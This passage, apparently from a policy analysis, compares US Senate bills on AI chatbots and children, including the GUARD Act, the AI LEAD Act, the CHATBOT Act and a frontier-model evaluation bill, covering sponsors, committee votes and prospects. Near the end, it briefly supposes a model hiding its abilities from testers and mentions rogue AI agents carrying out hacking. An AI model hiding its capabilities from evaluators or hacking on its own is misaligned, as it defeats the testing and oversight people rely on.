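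Durbin previewed the bill at the September 2025 hearing where parents testified. Its endorsers include child safety groups, trial lawyers and Encode AI, which also campaigns for laws on frontier AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill gained two cosponsors in March 2026, the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King, but Hawley is its only known Republican sponsor. It was still in the Judiciary Committee that June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

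### Several bills waiting for the floor

The GUARD Act does not appear to have had a floor vote by December 2026. In early September, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an advocacy page, described it as awaiting floor action. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version on the day of the Senate markup.

It also has competition from three bills on children and AI, which the Commerce Committee approved by voice vote on August 5, again with bereaved parents in the room. Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz wrote the most important, the CHATBOT Act. It would have parents supervise children's use of chatbots through family accounts and would require parental consent before a teenager could open an account. Companies would have to set the strictest protections by default and make reasonable efforts to stop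 chatbots from helping a minor commit suicide.

The other two bills are narrower. Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit how long a chatbot could remember their conversations. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed the bill's provision allowing individuals to sue. Tammy Duckworth's bill on AI toys would order a study and an action plan.

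The CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act differ on who should decide whether a teenager may have an AI companion. Cruz would leave more of the decision to parents, while Hawley and Blumenthal would take it away from them. Senate leaders could pass both, but they may prefer to settle on one approach first. Senators offered more proposals over the summer, including one from John Curtis and Adam Schiff in June and another from Andy Kim and Jon Husted in July.

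*Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that Cruz planned to seek floor votes on his committee's bills and continue talks with the House. The House had passed its own package of child safety measures in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Even overwhelming support in the Senate may not be enough for a bill to become law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn and Blumenthal lead, passed the Senate 91–3 in the previous Congress and then died in the House.

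### Comparing the bills

The GUARD Act and the evaluation bill have the same lead sponsors and appeared a month apart, but have little else in common. The AI LEAD Act is a useful third case because it shares some features with each.

| | GUARD Act | AI LEAD Act | Evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sponsors | 20 | At least 4 | 3 |
| Committee | Judiciary, where both lead sponsors sit | Judiciary, where both lead sponsors sit | Commerce, where neither lead sponsor sits |
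| Identifiable victims at introduction | Children harmed after using chatbots | The same children, and anyone else an AI system harms | None |
| Regulated firms | Those offering chatbots to the public | AI developers and some businesses using their systems | Developers of the largest models |
| White House position | Unclear | Unclear | Opposed |
| Progress | Cleared committee 22–0 | In committee as of June 2026 | In committee |

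Each of these differences could explain why only the GUARD Act advanced. A senator who voted against it would have had to do so in front of parents who were pressing its sponsors to keep their promises, whereas superintelligence had no victims yet who could attend a markup. The GUARD Act also requires less of the largest AI companies, since they can still release any model to adults. Character.AI, a leading AI companion company, was already restricting minors' access before the committee voted.

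The AI LEAD Act's failure to advance suggests that sympathetic victims and a friendly committee are not enough to move a bill. The act, a Hawley bill about ordinary product liability, attracted almost as few senators as the evaluation bill, so the evaluation bill's shortage of cosponsors may have nothing to do with effective altruism. But the AI LEAD Act has a disadvantage of its own, because Republicans have long been wary of laws that create more work for trial lawyers.

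Isolating the effect of the safety label would require two bills that differed only in whether people associated them with the safety community. No such pair exists, and one would be hard to construct because any bill about loss of control is likely to attract the label. The GUARD Act's success is also weak evidence about whether the label is toxic. Few people associate the bill with the safety community, so it was about equally likely to clear committee either way.

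Comparing how the same senators treated different proposals is more informative. Cruz, Thom Tillis and John Kennedy sit on the Judiciary Committee, whose 22 members unanimously backed the GUARD Act. Yet Cruz has not moved the evaluation bill out of his own committee, Tillis wanted the industry to lead on frontier AI, and Kennedy thought only a very small frontier measure could pass. The three evidently do not oppose every new rule for AI companies. But they may find the evidence of harm to children more convincing, which would be a judgment about the danger rather than about the people who warn of it.

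### Whether child protection helps frontier safety

The best argument that it does is about liability. The AI LEAD Act is not limited to children or chatbots, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to test its systems before anyone gets hurt. The act's definition of a developer includes a person who builds a system for their own commercial use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The act might therefore cover a company whose internal AI agent damaged another business, which the evaluation bill's ban on deployment would not. Liability would do less about a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and the lawsuits would come too late.

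Hawley has already extended the idea from chatbots to rogue AI agents. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who also sponsored the GUARD Act, proposed making the agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Blumenthal said at the GUARD Act markup that the bill had "directly resulted" from the work he and Hawley began in 2023, which included their framework on advanced AI.

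Child protection has also given safety groups some unlikely allies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists ARI and Encode AI among 18 supporters, alongside the America First Policy Institute and the Bull Moose Project, which had attacked the EA movement's spending. Cruz's committee published these names together, which is evidence that Republican leaders don't avoid safety groups altogether, although groups can gain acceptance much more easily by supporting parental controls than by warning about extinction.

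The GUARD Act would do almost nothing about frontier risk. A company could comply fully while releasing a model that hid its abilities from testers or helped an adult design a biological weapon. The committee's amendment moved the bill further from frontier regulation. The crimes in the original bill covered people who "design, develop, or make available" a dangerous chatbot, but the amended ones cover only those who make it publicly available. A new clause also bars the attorney general from writing rules about the development or general operation of AI beyond what the act covers.

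The two causes can also compete for time, as when Cruz put child safety ahead of his AI markup. All three known sponsors of the evaluation bill also sponsored the GUARD Act, but the other 17 GUARD Act sponsors are not known to have joined the evaluation bill. Some of those 17, like Murphy, have addressed advanced AI in other ways, but for most of them, protecting children from chatbots has not led to support for federal testing of frontier models.
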